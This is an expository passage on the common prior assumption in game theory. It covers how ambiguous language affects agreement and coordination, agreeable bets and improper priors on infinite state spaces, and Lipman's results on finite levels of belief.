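Suppose the common prior makes the three states equally likely. Let q be the unambiguous statement that the wavelength is between 399 and 404 nanometres, which is true at ω1 and ω2. At ω2, both players see a burgundy car. Player 1 concludes that the state is ω1 or ω2 and gives q probability 1. Player 2 concludes that it is ω2 or ω3 and gives q probability 1/2. They disagree about q even though they started with the same prior, received the same message and made no mistake.

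Players who receive the same word but read it differently can rule out different states, so whether they have the same information depends on what we count as information. Economists who defend common priors by arguing that people with the same information should have the same beliefs must therefore define information by the states people rule out, not just by the messages they receive.

In this example, each player also gives probability 1/2 to the other having seen a different colour. Halpern and Kets ask how much the players must believe about one another's messages to guarantee equal posteriors. They assume a common prior that gives every cell positive probability. A signal σ is *common* at a state if every player receives it there. A common signal does not guarantee equal posteriors, even without ambiguity. Suppose that states x and y are equally likely, and that both players receive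 σ at x, but only player 2 receives it at y. At x, player 1 is certain of x, but player 2 gives x probability 1/2.

A common signal is *shared* if every player also believes that every player has received it. If the players have a common interpretation of a shared signal σ, their posteriors must be equal. Player 1's cell is the set of states where player 1 receives σ. Player 1 is certain that player 2 has received it too, so player 2's cell contains all of player 1's cell except perhaps a part with probability zero. The same holds with the players swapped, so the cells differ by at most a set with probability zero, and conditioning the common prior on either cell gives the same posterior.

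With ambiguity, players can receive the same signal and still assign different probabilities to a state. Suppose again that x and y are equally likely. Player 1 takes "player 1 receives σ" and "player 2 receives σ" to be true only at x, while player 2 takes both to be true at x and y. At x, each player is certain, according to their own reading, that both have received σ. But player 1's cell is {x} and player 2's is {x, y}, so player 1 gives x probability 1 and player 2 gives it probability 1/2.

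A signal is *public* if it is common belief that every player has received it. The signal in the last example is not public, because at x player 2 assigns probability 1/2 to y, where player 1 believes that nobody has received σ. If a signal is public, player 1 is certain that player 2 is certain of having received it. By A5, player 2 is certain of this only in player 2's actual cell, so player 1 is certain that the state is in that cell. The same is true with the players exchanged, and their posteriors are equal by the earlier argument.

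Halpern and Kets use "shared" differently in their 2012 paper. They call a signal *shared* if it is common belief that one player received it exactly when the others did. They call it *strongly shared* if it is also common belief that one player believes they have received it exactly when the others believe the same of themselves. In the two-state example, the signal is shared in this sense too, but not strongly shared, because at y player 2 believes they have received σ and player 1 does not. The table assumes that every player has received the signal.

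| Signal | What else must hold | Equal posteriors with a common interpretation? | Equal posteriors with ambiguity, under innermost scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Nothing | No | No |
| Shared (*Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*) | Everyone believes that everyone received it | Yes | No |
| Shared (2012 paper) | It is common belief that one player received it exactly when the others did | Yes | No |
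| Strongly shared (2012 paper) | It is also common belief that one player believes they received it exactly when the others believe they did | Yes | Yes |
| Public | It is common belief that everyone received it | Yes | Yes |

The equal posteriors in the last column are for events, which are sets of states. Players can still give different probabilities to a formula, because they may read it as different events, like p in the one-state model. Halpern and Kets also claim a converse, that a common signal must be public if posteriors are equal. That claim requires the players to agree about who received the signal. In a one-state model, posteriors are always equal, but player 1 might not count what happened to player 2 as "receiving σ".

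Under outermost scope, even a public signal does not guarantee equal posteriors. In the four-car example, suppose both players have the uniform prior and player 1 hears the same word as player 2. If the car is car 1, both hear "scarlet", and according to each player it is common belief that both did. Player 1 learns nothing and gives r, that the car is 1 or 2, a probability of 1/2. Player 2 gives it probability 1. Each thinks the other's probability is the same as their own. Both players read r alike, so this is a counterexample to the 2012 paper's claim that public signals make the players' probabilities for every formula equal under outermost scope. The public signal does guarantee that each player, using their own reading for everyone, will calculate equal probabilities for both players.

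Crescenzi (2022), in *Coordination through ambiguous language*, studies players who agree on public instructions for what each should do on receiving each signal. Suppose player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and each earns 1 if they play (U, L) or (D, R) and nothing otherwise. The instructions are to play (U, L) on receiving σ and (D, R) on receiving σ′. In the two-state example, player 1 thinks that both players receive σ at x and σ′ at y, while player 2 thinks that both always receive σ. Both expect to succeed every time, so neither has a reason to disobey. But at y, player 1 follows the instruction for σ′ and plays D, while player 2 follows the instruction for σ and plays L.

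Crescenzi proves that, without ambiguity, instructions that nobody wants to disobey always produce a correlated equilibrium, in which all players have the same probability distribution over combinations of moves. With ambiguity, the result is a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which their distributions may differ. In the example, player 1 expects U and L half the time and D and R the other half, while player 2 always expects U and L.

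### Different readings or different priors

Ambiguity and different priors both allow players to disagree openly, but the two explanations are not equally general. Halpern and Kets show how to turn any structure with ambiguity into one with a common interpretation and different priors, in which the same formulas are valid under innermost scope. They make a copy of the state space for each player. In player i's copy, everyone reads the basic statements as player i does. Nobody can tell the copies apart, but each player is certain of being in their own. The one-state model then becomes a structure with two states, a and b, where p is true at a and false at b, player 1 is certain of a, and player 2 is certain of b. This is the earlier example of two players with private priors but no common prior. Even if the original structure had a common prior, the new one does not, since no two players give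 positive probability to the same state.

The reverse is not always possible. Halpern and Kets give an example with three players and two states, where everybody takes p to be true in one state and false in the other. Player 1 knows the state, while players 2 and 3 know nothing about it and give p the probabilities 2/3 and 3/4, respectively. Suppose some structure with a common prior ν, and possibly ambiguity, made the same formulas valid under innermost scope.

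1. Player 2's probability for p is 2/3 at every state, so averaging over player 2's cells gives ν(T_2(p)) = 2/3. In the same way, ν(T_3(p)) = 3/4. This would be possible if players 2 and 3 meant different things by p.
2. In the original structure, players 2 and 3 are both certain that p is true exactly when player 1 believes it, so B_2(p ⇔ B_1p) and B_3(p ⇔ B_1p) are valid. They must be valid in the new structure too.
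3. Let E be the set of states where player 1 believes p. All players agree about which states these are, because innermost scope gives B_1p the same truth value for everyone.
4. By the formulas in line 2, both T_2(p) and T_3(p) differ from E only by sets with prior probability zero. So ν(E) would have to be both 2/3 and 3/4.

No structure with ambiguity makes the same formulas valid as this one, not even one whose players have different priors. The formula p ⇔ B_1p is valid, and all players read B_1p the same way, so they must also read p the same way.

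Ambiguity can therefore explain an open disagreement only if the players cannot connect the disputed statement to something they all read the same way. Two people may openly disagree about whether tomorrow will be "wet" because they use the word differently, but not if both are certain that it will be wet exactly when a particular gauge collects a millimetre of rain. More generally, with a common prior and innermost scope, the proof of the agreement theorem works without change for any statement the players read alike. In the burgundy example, the players' probabilities for q differ at ω2, but neither player knows the other's.

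This limits how well ambiguity can explain the puzzle that led Halpern and Kets to study it. People constantly trade shares, which seems to require common knowledge that the traders disagree about what the shares are worth. But traders who disagree about the price of a share in dollars a year from now are unlikely to be reading the words differently.

Halpern and Kets give an example of open disagreement about an unambiguous statement, but the example has no common prior. A central bank will announce either that the economy is burgeoning or that it is not, and there are three equally likely states of the economy, ω1, ω2 and ω3. Player 1 thinks "burgeoning" is true at ω1 and ω2, and player 2 thinks it is true at ω2 and ω3. Both trust the bank to tell the truth, so they disagree about what it would announce at ω1 and ω3.

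| State of the economy | Announcement player 1 expects | Announcement player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| ω1 | Burgeoning | Not burgeoning |
| ω2 | Burgeoning | Burgeoning |
| ω3 | Not burgeoning | Burgeoning |

If the bank announces that the economy is burgeoning, player 1 gives ω1 and ω2 probability 1/2 each, and player 2 does the same for ω2 and ω3. An unambiguous statement that is true only at ω1 and ω2 then has probability 1 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2. Everyone heard the announcement, so these probabilities are common knowledge, and player 1 would happily pay 3/4 to player 2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The players have the same prior over the three states of the economy, but different priors over combinations of a state and an announcement.

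Ambiguity allows fewer differences in belief than different priors do, which Halpern and Kets regard as an advantage. In 1995, Morris argued that economists should explain behaviour by different priors only when they can imagine where the differences came from. Different readings of the same words are one possible source, but the three-player example shows that they can't account for every difference in priors.

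### Which axioms survive

With ambiguity, a formula is valid if it is true at every state according to every player. If we assume nothing about priors, the same formulas about probability and common belief are valid with or without ambiguity, under either scope, so the axioms are also the same. Any formula valid with a common interpretation stays valid under innermost scope because we can copy the state space as above. It also stays valid under outermost scope because we can give all players player i's reading, which produces a structure with a common interpretation and doesn't change what is true according to i.

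Formulas about knowledge are different. Under innermost scope, K_jφ ⇒ φ is no longer valid. In the one-state model, player 2 knows ¬p, but according to player 1, p is true. The formula is still true according to player j, and since every reading belongs to some player, the weaker formula

(K_1φ ⇒ φ) ∨ … ∨ (K_nφ ⇒ φ)

is valid, where ∨ means "or". Halpern, in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, found the same pattern in a logic for vague words such as "sweet". Each state there has an objective part, such as the number of grains of sugar in a cup of coffee, and a subjective part for each agent, which may include where that agent draws the line between sweet and not sweet. A statement is definitely true according to agent j if j takes it to be true in every state with the same objective part. What is definitely true according to j may be false according to somebody else, so Halpern keeps the axiom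 "if φ is definitely true according to j, then φ" only for formulas whose form guarantees that all agents read them alike. For other formulas, Halpern uses a disjunction like the one above, and proves that the resulting system is complete.

Under outermost scope, K_jφ ⇒ φ remains valid, because player i takes K_jφ to be true at ω only if φ, as i reads it, is true throughout j's cell, which contains ω. When information comes in words, the second half of A6 ensures that ω also belongs to j's cell as i understands it.

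The two scopes also differ when players share a common prior. Halpern and Kets prove that under outermost scope, every formula that is valid with a common prior and a common interpretation remains valid with a common prior and ambiguity. The earlier argument still works because assigning player i's reading to every player doesn't change the priors. So Halpern's axiom, which rules out common knowledge of a disagreement in expectation, still holds, as does its counterpart for common belief.

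The axiom fails under innermost scope because the one-state model has a common prior but makes ¬CB_G(B_1p ∧ B_2¬p) false. Halpern and Kets use this formula to show that ambiguity reduces the set of valid formulas when there is a common prior. Their argument requires a universal common prior, which gives positive probability to every belief-closed set.

Part of the axiom remains valid under innermost scope. If every formula in an instance of the axiom describes only probabilities and common beliefs, all players interpret it the same way, and the instance is still valid when the common prior gives positive probability to every belief-closed set. For example, it cannot be common belief that player 2 gives B_1p a probability of 2/3 while player 3 gives it 3/4. This rules out the beliefs in the three-player example, because players 2 and 3 are certain that p and B_1p are equivalent and must give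 them the same probability. The formulas that a common prior makes valid under innermost scope therefore lie strictly between those valid in all structures and those it makes valid under outermost scope. Halpern and Kets left open how to axiomatize them elegantly and completely.

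## What changes with infinitely many states

Having infinitely many states affects the betting test for a common prior, unlike ambiguous words, which have no effect because a bet assigns payoffs to states and not to statements. Suppose the states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Player 1's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, and player 2's are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. Each player gives each number in a two-number cell probability 1/2. Call this structure the even chain.

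Like the earlier frame of positive and negative whole numbers, the even chain has no common prior, because all its states would need the same probability.

With finitely many states, two prior sets that do not meet always have a gap between them, and a plane through that gap defines an agreeable bet. Here the sets come arbitrarily close without meeting. The uniform distribution over 0 to 2N is a prior for player 1, because 0 to 2N is a union of player 1's cells. The uniform distribution over 0 to 2N + 1 is a prior for player 2. The two priors' probabilities for any event differ by at most 1/(2N + 2), which shrinks to zero as N grows.

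### What counts as a bet

The even chain has an agreeable bet in the sense used so far, where every player expects a gain in every state. In one such bet, player 2 pays player 1 the amount (−1)^n (n + 1)/(n + 2) in state n, where a negative amount means player 1 pays.

| State | Player 1's payoff | Player 1's expected gain | Player 2's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 1 | −2/3 | 1/24 | 1/12 |
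| 2 | 3/4 | 1/24 | 1/40 |
| 3 | −4/5 | 1/60 | 1/40 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 1/60 | 1/84 |

The expected gains are always positive but shrink towards zero. No bet with bounded payoffs can avoid this. If each player always expected to gain at least δ, player 1 would have to receive at least δ in state 0. Player 2 would have to receive at least 2δ more in state 1 than player 1 received in state 0, player 1 at least 2δ more again in state 2, and so on. The payoffs would therefore exceed every bound.

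The players have no common prior, and whether they can agree on a bet that reveals this depends on how a bet is defined. They can if each player will accept any positive gain, but not if each requires some fixed minimum gain, however small.

Allowing unbounded payoffs would not help, because players who do share a prior could then also bet. *Countable Spaces and Common Priors* (Hellman 2012) gives an example with the same cells, in which each player gives the smaller number in a pair probability 2/3. The common prior is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and player 1 receives 1, −3, 7, −15 and so on from player 2. Player 1 expects to gain 1 in state 0, and otherwise both players expect to gain 1/3. The usual averaging argument fails because the bet has no expected value under the prior. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives 1/2 − 3/4 + 7/8 − 15/16 and so on, which adds up to 2/3 if we group the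 terms by player 1's cells and to −1/3 if we group them by player 2's. From here on, all bets have bounded payoffs.

### Feinberg's counterexample

Feinberg found a structure with no common prior and no agreeable bet, even if the players' expected gains can be arbitrarily small. It is the even chain, except that in the cells {1, 2}, {5, 6}, {13, 14}, {29, 30} and so on, player 1 gives the smaller number probability 2/3 and the larger 1/3.

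If state 0 has a weight of 1, working along the chain gives state 1 a weight of 1, the next four states 1/2 each, the next eight 1/4 each, and the next sixteen 1/8 each. States 0 and 1 together have a total weight of 2, as does each later group, so the sum is infinite and no common prior exists.

In an agreeable bet, player 1 must win something in state 0, player 2 must win more than that in state 1, and the winnings must keep growing from state to state. At {1, 2}, player 1 considers the loss in state 1 twice as likely as the win in state 2, so the win must be more than twice the loss. The same is true at every uneven pair, so the payoffs more than double infinitely often and cannot be bounded.

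Weights like these, which have the right ratios within every cell but an infinite sum, are a *common improper prior*. The even chain has one too, with a weight of 1 on every state. Hellman proved that, with countably many states, players with no common improper prior always have an agreeable bet, and players with an ordinary common prior never do. The two chains show that players with a common improper prior but no ordinary one may or may not have an agreeable bet.

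Feinberg also proved that the betting test works if the state space is *compact* (roughly, the states in any infinite sequence must crowd around some state in the space) and the posteriors and payoffs vary continuously with the state. For example, the even chain becomes compact if we add a state ∞ that the numbers approach and that both players recognise. The uniform distributions over longer and longer stretches of the chain then converge to certainty of ∞, which is a common prior. There is no agreeable bet either, because at ∞ one player's gain is the other's loss. But this prior gives probability zero to the original chain, which is a component and still has no common prior of its own. Compactness therefore makes the test work only for the version of the common prior assumption that does not require any particular states to have positive probability.

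Hellman gives another sufficient condition for countably many states. If at least one player has finitely many cells, a common prior exists exactly when there is no agreeable bet.

### Three degrees of consistency

*Belief consistency and trade consistency* (Lehrer and Samet, 2014) matches three conditions on bets with three conditions on beliefs, for countably many states. It uses common ε-priors, which are distributions within a distance ε of every player's prior set.

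| Condition on bets | Equivalent condition on beliefs | Example that meets no stronger condition |
|---|---|---|
| No bet gives every player an expected gain above some fixed positive amount in every state | There is a common ε-prior for every ε > 0 | Even chain |
| No bet gives every player an expected gain in every state | As ε shrinks, some cell's probability under the common ε-priors shrinks infinitely more slowly than ε | Feinberg's chain |
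| In some cell, the gain a player can expect shrinks to zero as the expected losses allowed to the players do | There is a common prior | |

With finitely many states, all these conditions are equivalent. The two chains differ in the middle row because of the size of the error left by cutting each one off after many states. The uniform distribution over the first N states of the even chain is a prior for one player, and it fails for the other only because the last state has lost its partner. That state has probability 1/N, the same as state 0, so the error is as large as the probability of player 1's cell {0}. In Feinberg's chain, if we cut off the weights after K groups and divide by their total, 2K, state 0 has probability 1/(2K) and the unpaired last state has only 1/(K × 2^K), so the error becomes negligible compared with the probability of state 0 as K grows.

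Samet's test by repeated questions carries over better than betting does. Suppose there is one component and every posterior gives positive probability to every state in its cell. Hellman proved that the players then have a common prior exactly when, for every bounded quantity that is never negative and not always zero, the answers approach the same positive limit in every order of questioning. In the even chain, ask for the probability of state 0. If the state is 0, player 1 answers 1, player 2 expects this answer to be 1/2, and player 1 expects player 2's answer to be 1/2. The next answers are 3/8, 3/8, 5/16 and 5/16, and they continue to fall toward zero. The answers also approach zero if player 2 starts, so the two orders agree, and the test rules out a common prior only because it requires a positive limit.

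### A prior for the whole but not for the parts

With uncountably many states, players can have a common prior on the whole state space but none on any component. Simon (2000), in *Common Prior Assumption in Belief Spaces*, constructed an example with four players. Its states describe only what the players know about one statement, what they know about one another's knowledge of it, and so on. The players' posteriors all come from one prior and vary continuously with the state, and every probability they assign to an event is 0, 1/2 or 1.

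*Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, by Hellman and Levy, describes a version for two players. The following simpler structure works in the same way. A state consists of a point x on a circle of circumference 1 and a letter, A or B. Player 1 learns the point but not the letter. Player 2 cannot tell (x, B) from (x + c, A), where c is a fixed irrational number and x + c is the point reached by moving a distance c around the circle. Each player assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two states they cannot tell apart. The uniform distribution over points and letters generates these beliefs.

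Player 1's cell links (x, A) to (x, B), player 2's cell links (x, B) to (x + c, A), and so on. Because c is irrational, this path never returns to its starting point. The component is therefore a chain of evenly split pairs that is infinite in both directions, and it has no common prior. This is consistent with there being a prior on the whole circle, because that prior gives each component probability zero.

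Within any one component, the players have an agreeable bet with bounded payoffs, like the one in the even chain. Defining this bet requires choosing a state to count from, and making that choice for every component at once produces payoffs that are not measurable, so they have no expected value under the prior. If they were measurable, the players would have an agreeable bet on the whole state space, which their common prior excludes. Before learning anything, the players could not agree on a bet, but whatever they then learned, they would have a bet they could agree on. Aviad Heifetz had conjectured that the willingness to bet would at least be the same before and after the information arrives, and Hellman and Levy's examples refute this.

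They also identify when the anomaly disappears: each posterior must give positive probability to at most countably many states, and some countable list of events must generate all the events that can be common knowledge. The circle violates the second condition. Any event that can be common knowledge there must be unchanged by a rotation through c, and every such event has probability 0 or 1. If countably many of these events could distinguish the components, one component would have probability 1, but every component has probability 0.

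### Priors that add up only finitely often

An ordinary probability distribution is countably additive, meaning that the probability of a union of countably many mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. A *charge* only has to satisfy this for finitely many events. It can therefore give every whole number probability zero and the set of all whole numbers probability one, as a limit of the uniform distributions over 0 to N would as N grows.

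In *Charges and Bets*, Hellman and Pintér keep their definition of a prior in terms of average posteriors, but let the prior be a charge. They prove that, for any state space and any number of players, the players have a common prior exactly when there is no agreeable bet. A bet involves finitely many players, and their expected gains must stay above some fixed positive amount. As in the finite case, the proof separates the players' sets of priors. This works because every sequence of charges has a limit point that is also a charge, so sets of priors with no common member must have a gap between them. Ordinary distributions don't always have such a limit point.

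The limit of the uniform distributions is a common prior for the even chain in this sense. But in every state the players still expect to gain from the bet in the table above, so a common prior no longer rules out all such bets. Under the charge, their average gain is zero, because for any positive amount, only finitely many cells have gains at least that large, and those cells have probability zero.

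When the posteriors are ordinary distributions and the events are closed under countable unions, a common prior that is a charge exists exactly when, for any distance, however small, some ordinary distribution lies within that distance of every player's prior set. For countable structures, this is the weakest condition in Lehrer and Samet's table. The charge is a compact way to state the condition, and we need not assume that the players ever held a charge as their belief.

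Charges also lack much of what makes a prior useful. In both chains, every cell has probability zero under the charge, so the prior does not determine what the players should believe once they know their cells. Problems can arise even if every cell has positive probability. In an example from Hellman and Pintér, a state consists of a letter, A or B, and a whole number n. The charge gives each (A, n) probability 1/2^(n+2) and each (B, n) probability zero, but it gives all the B states together probability 1/2. Player 1 learns the number, conditions on it, and becomes certain of A whatever the number is. Player 2 learns nothing and gives A probability 1/2. Both would accept a bet in which player 1 wins 1 if the letter is A and loses 2 if it is B. Both conditioned the same charge correctly, but it does not count as a prior for player 1, because player 1's average posterior for A is 1, while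 the charge gives A probability 1/2.

Another of their examples takes the earlier pair of states, in which player 1 is certain of one and player 2 of the other, and makes a separate copy of it for every real number. Only finite sets of states and their complements are events. The charge that gives every finite set probability zero is then a common prior, even though in each copy the players have common knowledge that they totally disagree. They cannot make the obvious bet, which pays player 1 in one state of each pair and player 2 in the other, because the states where each player wins form an infinite set with an infinite complement, which is not an event. If every set were an event, the players could make this bet and would have no common prior. Restricting the events in this way can also leave players without beliefs about one another's beliefs, since "player 2 considers rain possible"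 may not be an event, in which case player 1 cannot give it a probability.

### Consistency without a prior

A charge also fails to represent the version of the assumption that requires a common prior giving every cell positive probability, and no such prior exists when there are uncountably many cells. By Morris's theorem, a finite structure has such a prior exactly when it has no acceptable bet. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, revised February 2026) therefore starts from the absence of acceptable bets. Since an acceptable bet needs only one player to expect a gain in one state, it doesn't matter whether gains shrink towards zero.

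Their condition on beliefs, *strong consistency*, comes from rearranging an equation that holds in the finite case. (Lehrer and Samet use the same name for the existence of a common prior.) In the card example, the dealer's distribution is a mixture of player 1's posteriors and also a mixture of player 2's. Setting the mixtures equal and solving for player 1's posterior on {α, β} gives

3/2 × (player 2's posterior on {α, β, γ}) + 1/2 × (player 2's posterior on {δ}) − (player 1's posterior on {γ, δ}).

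Strong consistency can be defined without referring to the common prior. Two players' beliefs are strongly consistent if each posterior of either player equals a combination of the other player's priors minus a combination of the player's own other posteriors, both with nonnegative weights. With infinitely many states, it is enough for such differences to approximate each posterior as closely as we like, as measured by the expected values of bounded payoffs.

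Hellman and Pintér prove that, for any state space, beliefs are strongly consistent exactly when there is no acceptable bet. Suppose there is an acceptable bet between two players. Player 1's payoff then has an expected value of at least zero under each of player 1's posteriors and at most zero under each of player 2's. Any combination of player 2's posteriors minus a combination of player 1's therefore also gives it at most zero. If we can approximate each of player 1's posteriors by such differences, player 1 never expects a gain, and by the same reasoning neither does player 2. Conversely, if we cannot approximate a posterior this way, some payoff function separates it from all these differences, and that function is an acceptable bet.

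The two chains give different answers. Player 1's posterior in state 0 is certainty of 0. In the even chain, it equals

2 × (player 2's posterior on {0, 1}) − 2 × (player 1's posterior on {1, 2}) + 2 × (player 2's posterior on {2, 3}) − …,

plus one unit of probability on the last state we have reached. However far we go, this remainder stays the same size. The corresponding acceptable bet pays player 1 one unit in every even state and costs player 1 one unit in every odd state. Player 1 expects to gain 1 in state 0, and all other expectations are zero. In Feinberg's chain, the remainder halves at every uneven pair, so the approximation becomes as good as we like. Any acceptable bet there would need payoffs that double without end, so the beliefs are strongly consistent, although the players have no ordinary common prior.

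Hellman and Pintér's two main examples each give a chain a common prior by making a copy of it for every number between 0 and 1. The events are the countable sets of states and their complements. Each chain, taken alone, would need weights with an infinite sum, so a common prior must give every state probability zero. In both examples, the only common prior is therefore the distribution that gives countable sets probability zero and their complements probability one. It is countably additive, so it is an ordinary probability distribution and not just a charge. The players have an acceptable bet with copies of the even chain, because they can use the alternating payments on one copy and pay nothing on the others, but they have none with copies of Feinberg's chain.

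The players' prior sets therefore have the same intersection in both examples, but only one pair of players has strongly consistent beliefs. Hellman and Pintér conclude that with infinitely many states, no distribution or set of distributions can in general represent what a common prior with full support represents in a finite structure. They prefer to speak of "consistency of beliefs" instead of a common prior.

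Hellman and Pintér's examples show that the probability distributions the players have in common do not always determine whether there is an acceptable bet. A test based on improper priors, whose weights have an infinite sum, is still possible because the improper priors of the two chains differ. In the even chain every state has weight 1, and in Feinberg's the weights fall towards zero. In any chain of this shape with positive posteriors, an acceptable bet exists exactly when all the weights stay above some positive number. This is because, in an acceptable bet, the amount that changes hands in a state multiplied by the state's weight can never fall from one state to the next. If the weights approach zero, the payoffs therefore grow without limit. If the weights stay above a positive number, we can keep the product constant and the payoffs bounded. Lehrer and Samet likewise use improper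 priors to determine how consistent the beliefs in such chains are.

Whether posteriors meet their condition can also depend on which sets of states the modeller counts as events. In a supplement, Hellman and Pintér return to a single even chain and allow only finite sets and their complements as events. The even numbers are then not an event, so the alternating bet is unavailable and the same posteriors become strongly consistent. The theorem holds in both settings.

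Hellman and Pintér admit that strong consistency looks strange and lacks an intuitive interpretation, and they consider this unavoidable. In a finite structure, if there are no acceptable bets, there must be a distribution from which the players could have started, which gives a reason apart from betting to call their beliefs consistent. In an infinite structure, strong consistency comes close to restating, in terms of beliefs, that there is no acceptable bet.

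## How much a common prior restricts what players believe

The theorems about betting and agreement depend on common knowledge, which involves infinitely many levels of belief. A player's first-level beliefs are about the facts, second-level beliefs are about the other players' first-level beliefs, and so on. Lipman proved that in finite structures, a common prior implies very little about any finite number of these levels.

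### Replacing different priors with different information

In Lipman's earlier example of two players who cannot tell two states apart, player 1 assigns probability 2/3 to state a and player 2 assigns it 1/3. Suppose player 1 owns an asset worth 1 in state a and 2 in state b. Player 1 values it at 4/3 and player 2 at 5/3, so if player 2 buys it for 3/2, each expects to gain 1/6. All of this is common knowledge.

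Lipman imitates these beliefs under a common prior by copying the two states and turning the difference of opinion into a difference of information. Four copies of each state are enough for two levels of beliefs. The asset is worth 1 in states a1 to a4 and 2 in states b1 to b4, and the common prior gives each of the eight states a probability of 1/8.

| Player | Cell | Probability that the asset is worth 1 |
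|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a1, a2, b1} | 2/3 |
| 1 | {a3, a4, b2} | 2/3 |
| 1 | {b3, b4} | 0 |
| 2 | {a1, b1, b2} | 1/3 |
| 2 | {a2, b3, b4} | 1/3 |
| 2 | {a3, a4} | 1 |

At a1, player 1 assigns probability 2/3 to the asset being worth 1, and player 2 assigns it 1/3, as in the original example. Player 1 is certain of player 2's probability, because it is 1/3 in all three states that player 1 considers possible (a1, a2 and b1). Player 2 is likewise certain of player 1's probability. The third level of beliefs is different, because player 1 thinks the state may be a2. In a2, player 2 would assign a total probability of 2/3 to b3 and b4, the two states in which player 1 would know that the asset is worth 2.

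In general, 2^N copies of each state reproduce the first N levels. Each of player 1's cells contains two copies of a and one of b, except for one leftover cell that contains the remaining half of the copies of b. Player 2's cells are the same with a and b swapped. The leftover cells get further from a1 as N grows, but each has prior probability 1/4 for every N, because a common prior makes the players' average probabilities of a equal. Player 1's average is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, and player 2's is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

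We cannot match every level of belief by making infinitely many copies, since no distribution gives infinitely many states the same positive probability. No other construction can match every level either, because all the levels together determine whether the players' beliefs fit a common prior, as Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985.

The leftover cells also affect what the players do. At a1 in the eight-state structure, each player expects to gain 1/6 from a sale at 3/2 and knows that the other does too. Suppose the sale goes ahead only if both agree to it. Player 1 would refuse to sell at b3 and b4, where the asset is worth 2, and player 2 would refuse to buy at a3 and a4, where it is worth 1. In the cell {a2, b3, b4}, player 2 could therefore buy only at a2, at a loss, and so refuses. In {a3, a4, b2}, player 1 could sell only at b2, also at a loss, and refuses too. Both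 might therefore agree only at a1 and b1. These states are equally likely, so the asset is worth 3/2 on average and neither player gains by trading at that price. With the original priors, both players would want to trade.

### Why a common support is enough

All of a player's priors that give positive probability to each of the player's cells have the same support, the set of states with positive probability. Lipman proved that beliefs at a state of a finite structure match those under some common prior, up to any finite level, if and only if it is common knowledge that the players' supports are the same. This condition fails in the earlier spelling example. If the common prior could give some cells zero probability, even this restriction on finite levels would nearly disappear.

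To see why no other condition matters, suppose that two players have no information and hold the distributions μ_1 and μ_2 over finitely many states. Arrange copies of the states in layers, with one copy of every state in each. Player 1's information cells are layer 1 alone, layers 2 and 3 together, layers 4 and 5 together, and so on. Player 2's are layers 1 and 2 together, layers 3 and 4 together, and so on.

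1. Give the copy of each state s in layer 1 the weight μ_1(s). Player 1's beliefs there are then μ_1.
2. Pick a number λ, and choose the weights in layer 2 so that the first two layers together give s the weight λμ_2(s). Player 2's beliefs in that cell are then μ_2.
3. Choose the weights in layer 3 so that the first three layers together give s the weight λ²μ_1(s). Layers 2 and 3 then give it (λ² − 1)μ_1(s), so player 1's beliefs in that cell are μ_1 again.
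4. Continue in this way for as many layers as needed, and divide all the weights by their total.

The weight of s in layer 2 is λμ_2(s) − μ_1(s), which is positive only if λ exceeds μ_1(s)/μ_2(s). Layer 3 similarly requires λ to exceed μ_2(s)/μ_1(s). If the players give positive probability to the same finitely many states, some λ exceeds all these ratios. The beliefs are wrong only in the last layer, where one player's cell lacks its second half, and we can put that layer as far from layer 1 as we like.

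A formula without a symbol for common knowledge or common belief describes only finitely many levels of belief. So if it is true at some state of a finite structure with a common support, it is also true at some state of a structure with a common prior. This is why Halpern's axiom against disagreement in expectation needs the symbol for common knowledge. Lipman concludes that any theorem about a single state that needs a common prior must also depend on infinitely many levels of belief.

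### Infinitely many states restrict finite levels too

With infinitely many states, there may be no λ greater than all the ratios. *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models* (Lipman, 2010) therefore adds a condition called *tail consistency* for structures with countably many states. The players must have priors ν_1, ν_2 and so on such that, for some fixed number L, no player's prior probability for a state is more than L times another player's probability for the same state.

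Suppose the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and player 1 gives state n probability 1/2^n and is certain that player 2 gives it 2/3^n. Under a common prior ν, player 1's cell has positive probability c, so the part of it in state n has probability c/2^n. Let T be the union of the cells in which player 2 gives each state n probability 2/3^n. Since player 1 is certain that the state is in T, the part of T in state n has prior probability at least c/2^n. But that probability is also ν(T) × 2/3^n, which is less than c/2^n for large n. Two levels of belief are therefore enough to exclude a common prior, even though both players give every state positive probability. No single formula about these beliefs can exclude one, because a formula contains only finitely many basic statements, and any finite number of these probabilities are compatible with a common prior.

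A common support is still enough if we can reach only finitely many states from the actual one in any fixed number of steps. Both chains from the last section have this property. At state 0 of the even chain, we can match the players' beliefs up to any level by cutting the chain off far away and using the uniform distribution over the remaining states. Lipman notes that the same is true of Ariel Rubinstein's "email game", in which two computers automatically confirm each other's messages until a message is lost. Rubinstein used the game to show that many levels of mutual knowledge can lead to different behaviour from common knowledge, and this result does not depend on a common prior.

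### Similar beliefs and different behaviour

Lipman's theorem implies that any beliefs are as close as we like to beliefs with a common prior, if "close" means that the two nearly match up to some high level. If the players lack a common support, small changes in their probabilities are enough to create one before the theorem is applied. Lipman (1997), in *Approximately Common Priors*, an early draft of the theorem, argued that it helps both sides of the dispute about the common prior assumption. Defenders can reply to critics that every set of beliefs nearly satisfies the assumption. But economists usually care about common knowledge, and players whose beliefs match up to a high level may still behave quite differently, as in the sale of the asset.

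Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs*, reversed the conclusion by defining closeness between beliefs in terms of behaviour. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some beliefs about the other players, who are also choosing best responses to some beliefs, and so on. In their definition, a sequence of beliefs approaches a limit only if, in every finite game, the actions that are rationalizable at the limit are exactly those that become almost rationalizable along the sequence. Beliefs with a common prior are then *nowhere dense*, meaning that every neighbourhood contains a smaller one with no such beliefs.

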